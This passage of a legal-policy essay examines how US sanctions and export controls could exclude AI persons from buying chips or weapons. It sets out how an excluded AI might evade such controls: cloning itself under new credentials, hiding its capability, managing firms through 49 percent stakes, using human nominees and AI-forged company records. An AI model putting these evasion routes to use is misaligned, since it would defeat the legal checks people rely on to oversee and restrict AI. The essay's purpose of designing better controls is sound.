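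Developers publish some models' weights online for anyone to download, which makes the weights a bit like a book. But everything on Congress's list informs or entertains people, whereas weights perform tasks when a computer runs them. The exemption also leaves out exports that the US controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. If the government controlled exports of a dangerous model's weights on those grounds, the exemption wouldn't cover those exports even if weights counted as books.

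IEEPA's exemption for information wouldn't help an excluded AI buy chips or weapons, since neither is information, but it might help the AI earn money. OFAC reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist, so a blocked foreign AI could perhaps sell Americans a finished novel but not write one on commission. More seriously, Americans might have a right to download a blocked AI's published weights, in which case IEEPA could stop the AI from trading but couldn't stop copies of it from spreading.

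### Blocking a whole class

U.S. sanctions can cover a whole class without OFAC listing every member by name. In 2016 President Obama blocked all property of the Government of North Korea and the Workers' Party of Korea in a single order. A 2012 order did the same to the Government of Iran and all Iranian financial institutions, whether or not they appear on OFAC's list. The Cuba rules, which rest on an older statute, cover Cuban nationals as well as the government, with exceptions for many who have moved abroad. In each case a bank must freeze any property it finds that belongs to a member of the class, even an unlisted one.

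A similar rule could block every AI person above some level of capability, or every AI person that had not passed a safety test. The government could soften the rule with a general licence for everything except weapons and large amounts of compute. The rule would cover new AIs from their first day, so officials wouldn't have to rush to add their names to a list.

This works for governments because outsiders can usually find out whether something belongs to one. A state oil company, for example, has a known owner. Capability is much harder to see. A chip seller can't tell from an order form how capable an AI buyer is, and the AI might have reasons to hide its ability. A rule based on capability would need somebody to test AIs and publish the results, which would mean the government was running something like a registry.

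### The constitutional objections

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, which usually means telling people the reasons and letting them respond. Companies have this protection, but no court has decided whether an AI person would. The Tornado Cash users also made a Fifth Amendment claim, but they lost it in the district court and did not appeal that part of the ruling.

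Listing one AI by name would raise familiar problems. In 2012 a federal appeals court found that OFAC had violated the due process rights of an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, by failing to give it adequate notice of the reasons for its listing. But the court left the listing in place because it thought better notice would not have changed the result. An AI person could reasonably demand the same notice, and a licence allowing a provider to host it so that it could respond.

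Blocking a whole class of AIs seems worse than blocking one, because most members have done nothing wrong and none of them gets a hearing. The usual reply is that general rules don't require individual hearings. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing each owner, because the owners could protect themselves through politics. That reply is weaker for AIs, which presumably can't vote. An AI should at least be able to argue that it doesn't belong to the class, for instance because a test overstated its abilities.

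The Constitution also bans bills of attainder, laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. In 1965 the Supreme Court used the ban to strike down a law that made it a crime for Communist Party members to serve as union officers. Opponents of an AI exclusion would say that it too condemns a group for what its members might do. The government would probably answer with a 2018 case, in which an appeals court upheld a law that stopped federal agencies from using software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The court thought Congress was protecting government computers, not punishing the company.

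A ban on selling weapons to AI persons looks much more like the Kaspersky law than the union law, because it is narrow and has an obvious protective purpose. Blocking everything an AI owns without giving it a way to show that it is safe looks more like punishment.

Congress could avoid much of this argument by limiting AIs' rights when it first grants them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and reassemble for different purposes. An AI could, for example, be able to make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote. If AI persons never had a right to buy weapons, a ban would not take that right away. This is the best reply to the constitutional objections, but it does not work for any AI that already has full rights.

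### Which AI is on the list?

The notice in which OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from the list also updated the entry for its co-founder Roman Semenov, so it shows how the agency identifies both software and a person. Semenov's entry includes his birth date, nationality, gender, passport and aliases. The Tornado Cash entry has a website, the year 2019 and dozens of wallet addresses. Unlike Semenov's birth date, which is fixed, wallet addresses are easy to replace because anyone can make a new wallet in seconds.

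There are four obvious ways to identify an AI. Officials could record its weights, usually as a hash, which is a short code computed from the weights that changes completely if even one weight changes. They could record a cryptographic key, a secret number the AI uses to sign its messages and payments. They could name its operator, the person or company that runs it. Or they could give it a registration number, like the ones ships keep when their names change.

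| Identifier | An exact copy | A version with further training | A merger with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Matches | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |
| Cryptographic key | Matches only if the copy has the key | Matches if it keeps the key | Matches if it keeps the key |
| Operator | Matches if the operator is the same | Matches if the operator is the same | Matches if the operator is the same |
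| Registration number | Depends on the registry's rules | Depends on the registry's rules | Depends on the registry's rules |

The weights seem closest to the AI itself, but listing them could cover too few systems or too many. Fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, gives a model a new hash even if it behaves almost exactly as before. Thousands of unrelated agents can also run on the same weights. Leibo and colleagues define an agent as its history of interactions together with its data, its tools and the code that connects them, running on top of a base model. If one customer's agent tried to buy missiles, blocking the weights would also shut down every other customer's agent running on them.

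An operator is the easiest of the four to find and fine, and in principle every AI has one today. But Leibo and colleagues expect AIs without an identifiable owner to become common. An AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers could outlive the person who set it up, or its owner could hide behind anonymous companies.

They find a precedent in maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or unknown, a court can arrest the ship and have it sold to pay the claim. They suggest a court could likewise seize an ownerless AI's capital or "arrest" its software. But unlike a ship, an AI can be in many places at once, so arresting one copy wouldn't stop the others.

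### Registration and digital outlaws

Humans find it hard to escape a bad record because they have one body and can't easily replace everyone who knows them. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and point out that AIs lack it. An AI under sanctions might clone itself and get new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company sometimes open a new one to escape the old one's debts. Any system that holds AIs accountable would have to create this friction artificially, and Leibo and colleagues sketch two ways to do so.

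In the individualist version, each agent has its own permanent identity. A registrar uses government documents and biometrics to check who operates the agent, and code hashes and audits to verify its software. It may also require a deposit, which the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. An agent that does harm loses its registration, but similar agents can continue to operate.

In the relational version, an agent's identity comes from its relationships with others. The registrar asks who created the agent, who has agreed to supervise it, which organisation it belongs to and perhaps whether its peers accept it. Several parties have to approve. When an agent does harm, its supervisors may lose some of their own privileges, its peers may go on probation, and later agents from the same line face closer checks.

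A registration certificate could become a condition of doing any business. Revoking it would make the agent what Leibo and colleagues call a "digital outlaw", after the medieval practice of withdrawing the law's protection from offenders. Other agents would have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves. The system might even let them seize its assets without liability. OFAC's sanctions don't go that far, since a blocked person still owns their property. Companies that provide base models would check each agent's credentials and look it up in a register of sanctions before letting it use their models.

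Like the registry in *Law at the Speed of AI*, this would shut out new copies that nobody had enrolled. The gatekeepers are the weak point. Leibo and colleagues assume that base model providers are already accountable, which is plausible for a company that rents out access to its own model, but much less so for a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs a downloaded copy can skip the check. Chip sellers and data centres would then have to ask for the certificate themselves.

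### A new agent or the old one?

A registry also has to decide whether an agent applying for a certificate is a barred agent under a new identity. Under the individualist approach, an agent is new if it starts from default settings, carries over no stored state from an earlier agent and has its own keys. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether an operator under sanctions should be allowed to create new agents. If so, they suggest keeping those agents on probation.

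Suppose a registry bars an agent called A for trying to buy weapons. A's operator starts B on the same base model, with new keys and an empty memory, and gives it the same instructions. B passes the technical test but will very likely do what A did. Under the relational approach, B inherits A's reputation through the operator that created both. It would need a new supervisor and a new organisation to vouch for it, and they would share the blame if it misbehaved. A blockchain could help by keeping a permanent record of which agent created which.

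The relational test catches more barred AIs in disguise, but it also catches more innocent agents. If A had created fifty agents before it went wrong, all fifty would be under suspicion, including any that had spent years doing bookkeeping. Merged models are even harder to judge, because developers can combine the weights of two models into one, and if only one parent is barred, neither test gives a clear answer. A cautious registry could treat the merged model as barred until it passed an examination. This would burden honest developers, but it would keep a barred AI from clearing its record by merging with one that isn't barred.

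None of this would help if an AI could borrow a human's identity. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might sell their credentials to AIs trying to evade sanctions. They suggest credentials that can't be transferred, perhaps secured with biometric checks. That would stop people from handing over their credentials, but someone could still use their own to buy chips on an AI's behalf.

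## Which companies would count as belonging to an excluded AI?

If an excluded AI and other blocked persons together owned at least half of a company, US law would treat the company as blocked too. An AI that ran a company without owning half of it would usually fall outside that rule. But OFAC has begun to penalise firms for dealing with a target who owned nothing on paper, and some of its reasons would apply to an AI that used hired humans to conceal its involvement.

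### The 50 percent rule

OFAC can't list every company its targets own, since a target can register a new one in a day. So it automatically treats an entity as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on the SDN List. A chip seller that checks only the list can therefore break the law by shipping to an unlisted company.

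OFAC has applied some version of the rule since at least 2008, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 13 August 2014 it announced that it would add blocked owners' stakes together, so a company is now blocked if two blocked people own 25 percent each. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* notes that the stakes count together even if OFAC blocked the owners under different sanctions programmes, say one over Russia and the other over drug trafficking.

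The change made checking customers more expensive. *New 50 Percent Rule*, a post on a sanctions-law blog, points out that companies used to need only the name of a customer's majority owner but now have to look up every owner.

The rule is based on ownership, not control, so it does not cover a company if a blocked person owns 49 percent of it and chooses its whole board.

### OFAC's examples

Indirect ownership counts only when it runs through companies that are themselves blocked. Someone applying the rule starts with the blocked person at the top and works down, adding up the full stakes of each company's blocked owners and ignoring all other owners. If the total reaches 50 percent, the company is blocked, and its own stakes in other companies count in full at the next level.

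Question 401 of OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives five examples with a blocked person, X, and companies A, B and C. The table adds X's economic share, the part of the bottom company's profits that would reach X if every company paid out all it earned.

| What X owns | What the companies own | Stake that counts | X's economic share | Is the bottom company blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of A | A owns 50% of B | 50% | 25% | Yes |
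| 50% of A, 50% of B | A and B own 25% of C each | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 50% of A, 10% of B | A owns 40% of B | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| 50% of A, 25% of B | A and B own 25% of C each | 25% | 18.75% | No |
| 25% of A, 25% of B | A and B own 50% of C each | 0% | 25% | No |

In the top row, X owns half of A and A owns half of B, so X has a claim to only a quarter of B's profits. B is still blocked, because A is a blocked person and OFAC counts A's whole stake in B, even though A has other owners. In the bottom row, X also has a claim to a quarter of C's profits, but neither A nor B is blocked, so X counts as owning none of C.

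If X owns 50 percent of a company that owns 50 percent of a second, and so on down to a fifth, X's economic share of the fifth company is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and that company is still blocked. But if X owned 49 percent of a holding company that owned all of a chip reseller, the reseller would not be blocked, even though X would have a claim to nearly half its profits.

The method has some justification, because someone who owns just over half of each company in a chain can usually pick the managers of all of them, even if little of the profit reaches that owner. For an AI exclusion, this power matters more than the profits because managers decide where a company's chips go. The method also spares a seller from multiplying percentages through six layers of companies. It fails when the AI controls a company while owning less than half of its shares.

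### Forty small shareholders

Suppose the government has blocked AI persons as a class, and forty of them each own 1.25 percent of a chip reseller. Together they own 50 percent, so the reseller is blocked. None of the forty controls it, and they may not know of each other. The company's US bank accounts would be frozen, even though humans own the other half.

A general licence for everything except weapons and large amounts of compute would soften this, provided it also covered companies that AI persons own. The chip reseller could then pay its staff and rent, but it still couldn't buy chips to sell, so it would be little better off than if it had closed.

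If one of the forty sold its shares, the total would fall to 48.75 percent, but the company might still be excluded. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) explains that the agency does not recognise an unauthorised transfer of blocked property that is in the United States or in a US person's hands, so the AI would need a licence to sell.

The problem is worse for companies whose shares trade on an exchange. The shares change hands all day, mostly through brokers who hold them for customers, so a company often doesn't know who its owners are. US securities law generally makes investors disclose a stake only when it passes 5 percent. Eleven excluded AIs with 4.9 percent each would together own 53.9 percent, and unless they were acting as a group, none would have to disclose its stake. A company could come under the exclusion during a day's trading without anybody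 noticing, and its suppliers would be strictly liable for their next shipment to it.

This rarely matters with human targets, because there are few of them and they seldom invest in the same firm. It would matter much more if AI persons prospered in the way Salib and Goldstein hope, because they would have savings to invest. Shares that AIs bought directly would count in full, but shares they held through an investment fund would not count unless AIs owned at least half of the fund.

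Adding up small stakes may still make more sense for AIs than for people, because forty copies of one model might vote the same way without discussing it, which forty unrelated AIs probably wouldn't do. A rule written for AI persons could add up the stakes of AIs from the same line and ignore very small stakes held by all the others. A registry of the relational kind that Leibo and colleagues sketch would record which AIs come from the same line. AIs from different lines could collude to exploit the exemption for very small stakes, but OFAC could list a company by name if it found out.

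### A manager that owns 49 percent

Suppose that a single blocked AI owns 49 percent of the reseller and has a contract to manage it. Humans own the other 51 percent and take no interest in the business. The reseller is not blocked under the 50 percent rule, even though the AI chooses the suppliers, sets the prices and decides who gets the chips.

Other rules would restrict the AI. OFAC says in Question 400 of its list that a blocked executive may not sign a contract for an unblocked company, because sanctions generally prohibit dealings that involve a blocked person even indirectly. A US seller could therefore sell chips to the reseller but could not negotiate with the AI that runs it. An American reseller couldn't employ the AI as a manager either, because it would be taking services from a blocked person.

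A foreign reseller with no US connection would generally be free to keep its AI manager. A human employee could sign the orders, and the US seller might never learn that an AI had written every email. OFAC could list the reseller by name, since many sanctions programmes allow it to designate companies that a target controls. But someone would first have to find out who controlled the reseller.

### The oligarch behind the trust

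OFAC's most detailed account of control without formal ownership concerns Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch and senator. According to OFAC (2025), managers of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, visited his estate in France in 2016 to show him prototypes from a US company, and he agreed to invest $20 million. After that, GVA dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, and the money came from a Guernsey company called Prosperity Investments.

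OFAC put Kerimov on the SDN List on 6 April 2018. GVA asked for a legal opinion, which concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it. OFAC considered that conclusion wrong. The opinion also warned that Kerimov must not be involved in any sale, even indirectly, but GVA still consulted Kerimov's nephew about attempted sales in 2019 and 2020. By April 2021 the investment was worth as much as $436 million.

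That month OFAC heard about a planned transfer of the shares. It traced them to Heritage Trust, which Kerimov's side had set up in Delaware in July 2017 to hold his American assets. In June 2022 OFAC blocked the trust, which then held about $1.3 billion, shortly before the money could leave the country.

In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the legal maximum. Of this, $214 million was twice the combined value of the four dealings OFAC objected to ($18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million). The other $1,988,868 was for the 28 months in which GVA failed to hand over documents OFAC had demanded.

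Kerimov's money also went into data centres. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, accepted $50 million in commitments from another company under Heritage Trust. A senior IPI member had met both Kerimov and the nephew. IPI's portfolio includes 82 data centres with more than 2.2 gigawatts of leased capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Sanctioned Dagestan Senator Revealed as Major Investor in US Data Centers* (2025).

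After Kerimov's listing, IPI did much of what a careful firm would do. It checked the names in the documents against the SDN List, found no matches, and got a written statement that Kerimov had no affiliation with the investor. Its lawyers said it did not have to freeze the account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of the investing company. But OFAC (2025) found that IPI had not told those lawyers about the meetings, or that it knew the nephew as Kerimov's representative. Over four years, IPI asked the investor for money 18 times, paid out profits 20 times and collected management fees 13 times. OFAC counted these as 51 apparent violations and settled the case in December 2025 for $11,485,352.

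A passive investor in a data-centre fund collects rent but has no right to use the servers, so Kerimov got money from this industry but no computing power. His case is still relevant to an AI buyer because a data centre would probably run the same checks on a new customer, and in his case none of them revealed a problem.

A week later, OFAC announced a $1,092,000 settlement with a lawyer and former US official who had managed a family trust for an oligarch whom OFAC had sanctioned on the same day as Kerimov. OFAC (2025) did not name either man. The lawyer had consulted several law firms, one of which investigated and concluded that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC replied that one of the oligarch's relatives still helped run the trust despite having no formal authority over it, and that the lawyer should have realised the oligarch was still making decisions through this relative.

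Vladimir Potanin, another Russian billionaire, transferred his Cypriot company, Sentimare, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his four minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks. In June 2024 the US listed Sentimare and all four foundations because Potanin controlled them.

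These cases suggest that OFAC can eventually reach hidden property, at least in the United States, but that doing so takes a long time. More than four years passed between Kerimov's listing and the freeze on his trust, and GVA's investment grew more than twentyfold in less than five years. An AI that wanted money to buy chips would be much stronger after four years of similar returns.

### Red flags for an owner with no family

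On 31 March 2026, OFAC published guidance on "sham transactions", in which a sanctions target gives up property on paper but keeps the benefit or control. OFAC lists seven red flags and says that no single flag or combination of flags is decisive. It wrote them with wealthy humans in mind, so some apply to an AI better than others.

| Red flag | Would it help to find an AI's hidden property? |
|---|---|
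| The terms make no commercial sense | Yes, if the AI sells its company for a dollar |
| The new owner is a relative or close associate | Partly. An AI has no relatives, but it has copies, a developer and former business partners |
| The transfer has no clear purpose, or the new owner has no relevant experience | Yes, if a student suddenly owns a company that buys server racks |
| The corporate structure is needlessly complex | Partly. An AI could produce a plausible business reason for every layer |
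| The blocked person is still involved | Yes, but outsiders may be unable to tell which AI is involved |
| The transfer happened close to the listing | Yes for one AI that OFAC lists by name. No for an AI that was blocked from its first day |
| People give evasive answers about the blocked person | Hardly, if the AI writes the answers |

Continued involvement is the most important of these, and it was the basis of the cases against GVA, IPI and the lawyer. In Kerimov's case, his nephew's repeated involvement was suspicious. But many ordinary companies use AI agents to order supplies or draft contracts, so a seller can't treat the presence of an AI as a warning sign. The seller would have to know whether the agent was the company's tool or a blocked AI person the company was working for.

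A class-wide block would have a bigger gap. OFAC recommends looking for red flags when someone has information that a blocked person used to hold an interest in the property. But an AI blocked from its first day might never own anything openly, using a nominee from the start, so there would be no transfer to examine.

Hiring a nominee is risky for the AI, though. Kerimov could rely on a nephew, whereas an AI would have to trust a stranger who legally owned the company and could keep it. The AI couldn't easily sue, because it would have to reveal the arrangement, and a court would probably refuse to enforce it. A nominee might also make more by informing on the AI than by working for it, since the Treasury can reward people whose information leads to sanctions penalties of more than $1 million.

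### Is there still a clear rule?

Many sanctions lawyers used to tell clients that a company was blocked only if blocked persons owned at least half of it. Davis Polk argues that the new guidance undermines that advice. OFAC had chosen a test based purely on ownership because companies could apply it, and had accepted that some companies under a target's control would escape. The agency now wants companies to weigh all the circumstances, including who has influence and who benefits. The firm complains that the guidance does not acknowledge the conflict with the older rule or give an example of a company that looked into a red flag and could safely go ahead.

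It also points out that many red flags have innocent explanations. Rich people put money in trust for their children for many reasons, and an owner who genuinely sells because of sanctions will naturally do so around the time of the listing. The firm considers the recent penalties very aggressive because the companies had relied on legal advice based on OFAC's own published rule.

OFAC says the 50 percent rule never covered everything. The law blocks any "interest" a target has in property, which OFAC defines to include practical and economic realities as well as legal title. Its published answers had already warned against dealing indirectly with a blocked person through a company they control. OFAC says in the guidance that the document does not have the force of law and that it doesn't want to disturb honest dealings in property that no blocked person has an interest in. Jenner & Block's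 *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* reads this as making the rule "a floor, not a ceiling".

The objection is a weak defence of GVA, whose managers knew whose money it was, and not a much stronger one of IPI, which kept the most important facts from its own lawyers. It is much stronger for the trust's manager, who took advice from several firms. That may be partly why OFAC settled for about a sixth of the $6.2 million starting point under its guidelines.

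An excluded AI that wanted chips could easily get around a pure ownership test by owning 49 percent of a company, just under a 50 percent threshold, and managing it. But a vague test of influence would be even harder on honest companies than it is under existing sanctions, because so many of them take advice from AI systems. A control test would therefore work only alongside a registry where companies could look up each AI agent.

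### How Britain and the EU test for control

British and EU sanctions already consider who controls a company as well as who owns it. Under Britain's Russia regulations of 2019, an asset freeze extends to a company if a listed person holds more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. The freeze also applies if it is reasonable to expect that the listed person could get its way in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means. This second test would probably cover a company if an excluded AI held 49 percent of its shares and a contract to manage it.

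EU guidance sets the ownership threshold at 50 percent and also lists signs of control, including the power to appoint most of the board, a dominant influence under a contract, and the right to use the company's assets. The asset test would be useful against an AI that owned no shares in a company but ran on its servers. If a listed person controls a company, the EU presumes that money paid to the company reaches that person, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

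The systems also differ on whether to combine small stakes held by separate listed persons. EU guidance adds them together, as OFAC does. Britain normally does so only if the holders have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights.

| System | Forty blocked AIs with 1.25% each | One blocked AI with 49% and a management contract |
|---|---|---|
| US 50 percent rule | Company blocked | Company not blocked |
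| EU | Company frozen | Company probably frozen |
| Britain | Not frozen unless the AIs act together | Company probably frozen |

Control tests are harder to apply, as two English cases from 2023 showed. In *Mints v National Bank Trust*, the Court of Appeal suggested that President Putin might count as controlling every company in Russia because he could get his way with any of them if he chose. A month later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge read the test more narrowly, looking for existing influence. Under the broader reading, a very capable AI that could take over almost any firm by persuasion or hacking would count as controlling nearly all of them.

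### A 50 percent rule for chips

Export controls had no general ownership rule of this kind until late 2025. BIS treated the subsidiaries of a company on the Entity List as legally distinct from it, so a chip seller could usually supply a subsidiary that was not itself listed.

The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, changed that. It automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any entity in which one or more listed entities held a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). An exporter also needed a licence if it knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but couldn't find out how much (International Trade Insights, 2025).

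The BIS rule would be a good default for AI buyers because it stops the sale until somebody establishes the facts about ownership, which gives a customer who wants the chips a reason to produce honest records. OFAC's rule leaves the seller to guess and penalises a wrong guess later. An AI with a hidden stake would still escape the BIS rule, because the duty to check begins only when the exporter knows that a listed owner exists.

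The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, and it was due to return automatically a year later unless BIS acted (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two countries.

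In early December 2026, the rule exists but does not apply. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that exporters should still look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent. An ownership rule aimed at AI persons could also become a bargaining chip if a large trading partner came to depend on AI-owned companies.

### Company registers and AI-made records

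These tests all depend on knowing who is behind a company, and AI tools may be making that harder to find out. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, examines how North Korea and Iran use AI to evade sanctions. It argues that AI mostly lets people use the same basic methods, such as shell companies and nominees, faster and on a larger scale.

Paperwork has until now been one of the few limits on evasion networks. People have to fill in consistent forms for each shell company, and they make mistakes. UN investigators once found several errors in the registration of a tanker, the *MT Koti*, and followed them to previously unknown smuggling networks. Arnold expects AI to produce consistent records for large numbers of companies, with invented directors and shareholders, and so remove many of the errors and shared addresses that investigators look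 for.

Arnold's evidence is stronger for forged identities than for networks of companies. North Korean IT workers already use AI to write job applications, create false personas and disguise their faces in live video interviews. US banks have reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023, and one AI tool sold to criminals costs $200. The prediction about shell companies rests mainly on interviews and published literature, with no figures for what a false company costs to set up, now or in the past. The forecast may also be too cautious, because Arnold did the research between June and November 2025 and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

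An excluded AI wouldn't need to buy such a tool, because it could write the records itself. It would still need a bank to open an account for each company, and a bank can ask to meet the director. Forged papers are much less useful if the bank does, which is another reason for an AI to hire real nominees.

The United States has given up most of its company ownership register. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, was meant to expose anonymous shell companies by making companies report who owns or controls them. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already filed.

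Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their owners, and only those owners who are not US persons. If an AI persuaded an American to set up a company in Delaware, FinCEN's ownership register would have no record of the company.

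Even a complete register of beneficial owners might not be able to list an AI. International standards usually define a beneficial owner as the natural person, meaning a human, who ultimately owns or controls a company. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) considers what happens when no human does. If a person sets up a company and lets an AI make all the decisions, the law could still name the founder as the owner. If someone only asks an AI to make money, and the AI forms companies on its own initiative, there may be no human owner to name.

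The campaign group's remedy is to count anyone who benefits financially from a company as an owner, as Colombia already does with people who have a right to dividends. That should work as long as humans collect the profits. But if an AI person kept its earnings and spent them on computing power, there would be no human beneficiary to register. A register meant to enforce an exclusion would therefore have to include AIs as company owners and identify each one.

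## Could secondary sanctions make foreign sellers refuse an excluded AI?

The threat of US secondary sanctions would probably deter most large foreign banks and chip companies from dealing with an excluded AI. It would have much less effect on small traders with no American business, and it might fail altogether in a large country that wanted AI persons as customers.

### How the US reaches foreigners

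If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sold servers to a blocked AI for Malaysian ringgit, and neither the goods nor the payment had any link to the United States, the sale would not break any US sanctions rule. Koning (2024), a blogger on money and payments, argues that primary sanctions mostly redirect trade, because firms from other countries take the business that Americans give up.

Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* explains that secondary sanctions let the United States restrict foreigners for certain dealings with a target, even when the deal has no American connection. OFAC can't fine a foreign reseller for such a deal, because the reseller has broken no law that applies to it. But OFAC can put the reseller on the SDN List, which bars Americans from dealing with it. For a foreign bank, OFAC can choose a milder penalty and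 stop American banks from holding accounts for it.

To show why foreign banks' accounts at American banks matter, the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of an Azerbaijani company that buys fertiliser from Belarus and pays in dollars. The buyer's and seller's banks each keep a dollar account at a large American bank, called a correspondent bank. JPMorgan deducts the payment from the Azerbaijani bank's account, Citibank adds it to the Belarusian bank's, and the two settle through the Federal Reserve. If the US sanctioned the Belarusian bank, Citibank would probably end the relationship. Dollars could then reach the Belarusian bank only through a longer chain of banks outside the US, with more checks and more risk at each step.

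In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) measured what banks lost when governments sanctioned them between 2021 and 2025. Among banks with at least one correspondent, 87% had one for dollars before the sanctions and 28% afterwards. European and Asian banks, as well as American ones, dropped the sanctioned banks, which even lost correspondents for the Chinese yuan. Most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian, and many faced European and British sanctions too, so a bank that only the US had sanctioned might lose less.

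### The foreign firm's choice

A foreign firm that cares only about money will keep dealing with a target if

π > p × L

where π is its yearly profit from the target, p is the chance that the US penalises it that year, and L is what it would lose without access to the US. The figures below are invented, with p set at 5%.

| Firm | Profit from AI customers (π) | Loss if the US cuts it off (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Chance of a penalty at which it should quit |
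|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | $20 million | $10 billion | $500 million | 0.2% |
| Regional cloud company | $5 million | $50 million | $2.5 million | 10% |
| Small trader with no US business | $2 million | $200,000 | $10,000 | None |

The bank should quit even if it thinks the chance of a penalty is only one in 300. Even a certain penalty shouldn't stop the trader, because it could pay $200,000 to set up again under a new name and still make a large profit. The cloud company's decision is close, so the US could change it by penalising a few of its competitors.

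Real banks are likely to be more cautious than the formula implies, because losing access to dollars could destroy a bank, and its managers can't average that outcome over many tries. But some banks have little to lose from being cut off. Koning's example is Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank.

Secondary sanctions can reach a trader that does no business in dollars because the trader still needs a bank, and the US can threaten that bank instead. This works as long as the trader can't find a bank that is as isolated from the US financial system as it is.

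The target can also pay firms to take the risk. Suppose a reseller would lose $30 million if the US cut it off, and thinks the chance of this is 10%. It would need an extra $3 million to accept an AI's order. If the order is for 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, that adds 10% to the price, which might matter little to a rich AI.

### What Russia's trading partners did

Before December 2023, Russia had replaced much of what it could no longer buy from the West. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that its imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned their export fell by 55%, but its total imports of those goods fell by only 27% through 2023. Funke and Wende (2025) estimate that countries outside the sanctions replaced about 45% of the lost imports across broad categories of goods, and nearly 70% for high-priority goods, the ones most useful to Russia's weapons makers. The higher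 rate for high-priority goods is discouraging for anyone who wants to deny a determined buyer a few critical items.

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114. According to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), the order allowed OFAC to sanction foreign banks that, even unknowingly, carried out significant transactions on behalf of certain blocked Russians. It also covered transactions and services that helped Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to include everyone blocked under the main Russia order. According to WTTL's *Over 300 New Russia Sanctions Issued*, this made it risky for a foreign bank to handle any large payment involving VTB or Sberbank, two of Russia's biggest banks.

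Banks reacted quickly. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia were delaying or refusing Russian payments. The most detailed account is Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's *Russia’s weak spot*, published by a Warsaw research centre in September 2024. They found the worst trouble in direct yuan payments from Russia to China. Banks also rejected payments for unsanctioned goods, such as clothing. By late August, banks in the Emirates were rejecting payments for Chinese electronics if the final customer was Russian.

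Some sellers began to check where their goods were going. CEPA's *The Slow Strangulation of Russia Sanctions* reports that Chinese suppliers at first asked no questions about goods bound for Russia and paid for from Kyrgyzstan, but later started to demand export declarations.

The effect on trade was much smaller than the effect on payments. Russia's imports in the first eight months of 2024 were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and some of that drop may have had other causes, such as the Russian central bank's very high interest rates. Exports to Russia from Turkey, Armenia, Kazakhstan and the EU fell by roughly 20% over seven months. China's fell by more than 10% in March and April, but in August they were 10% above the previous year's level. Chinese sales of sensitive goods such as lathes and excavators may have fallen for longer.

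Trade continued because it moved to firms with less to lose. The Bank of China, one of China's largest banks, stopped handling payments with sanctioned Russian lenders. *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (The Moscow Times, 2024) describes a workaround through small regional banks near the border, though Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński doubted that these banks could handle the volume. They also describe Russian companies opening subsidiaries abroad, hiring middlemen with no formal link to Russia, and paying in cash, gold or cryptocurrency. Small and medium-sized importers suffered most, because large ones had the lawyers and accountants to find new routes.

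The payment problems were continuing in June 2026, when Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin complained at a conference that payments now needed extra intermediary banks, which often rejected them without a detailed explanation (South China Morning Post, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation*, 2026). Sberbank has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the sanctions work.

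So the order made trade with Russia slower and more expensive but did not reduce it much. An AI buying chips under the same conditions would wait longer and pay more, but would probably get most of what it ordered.

### Operation Economic Outcast

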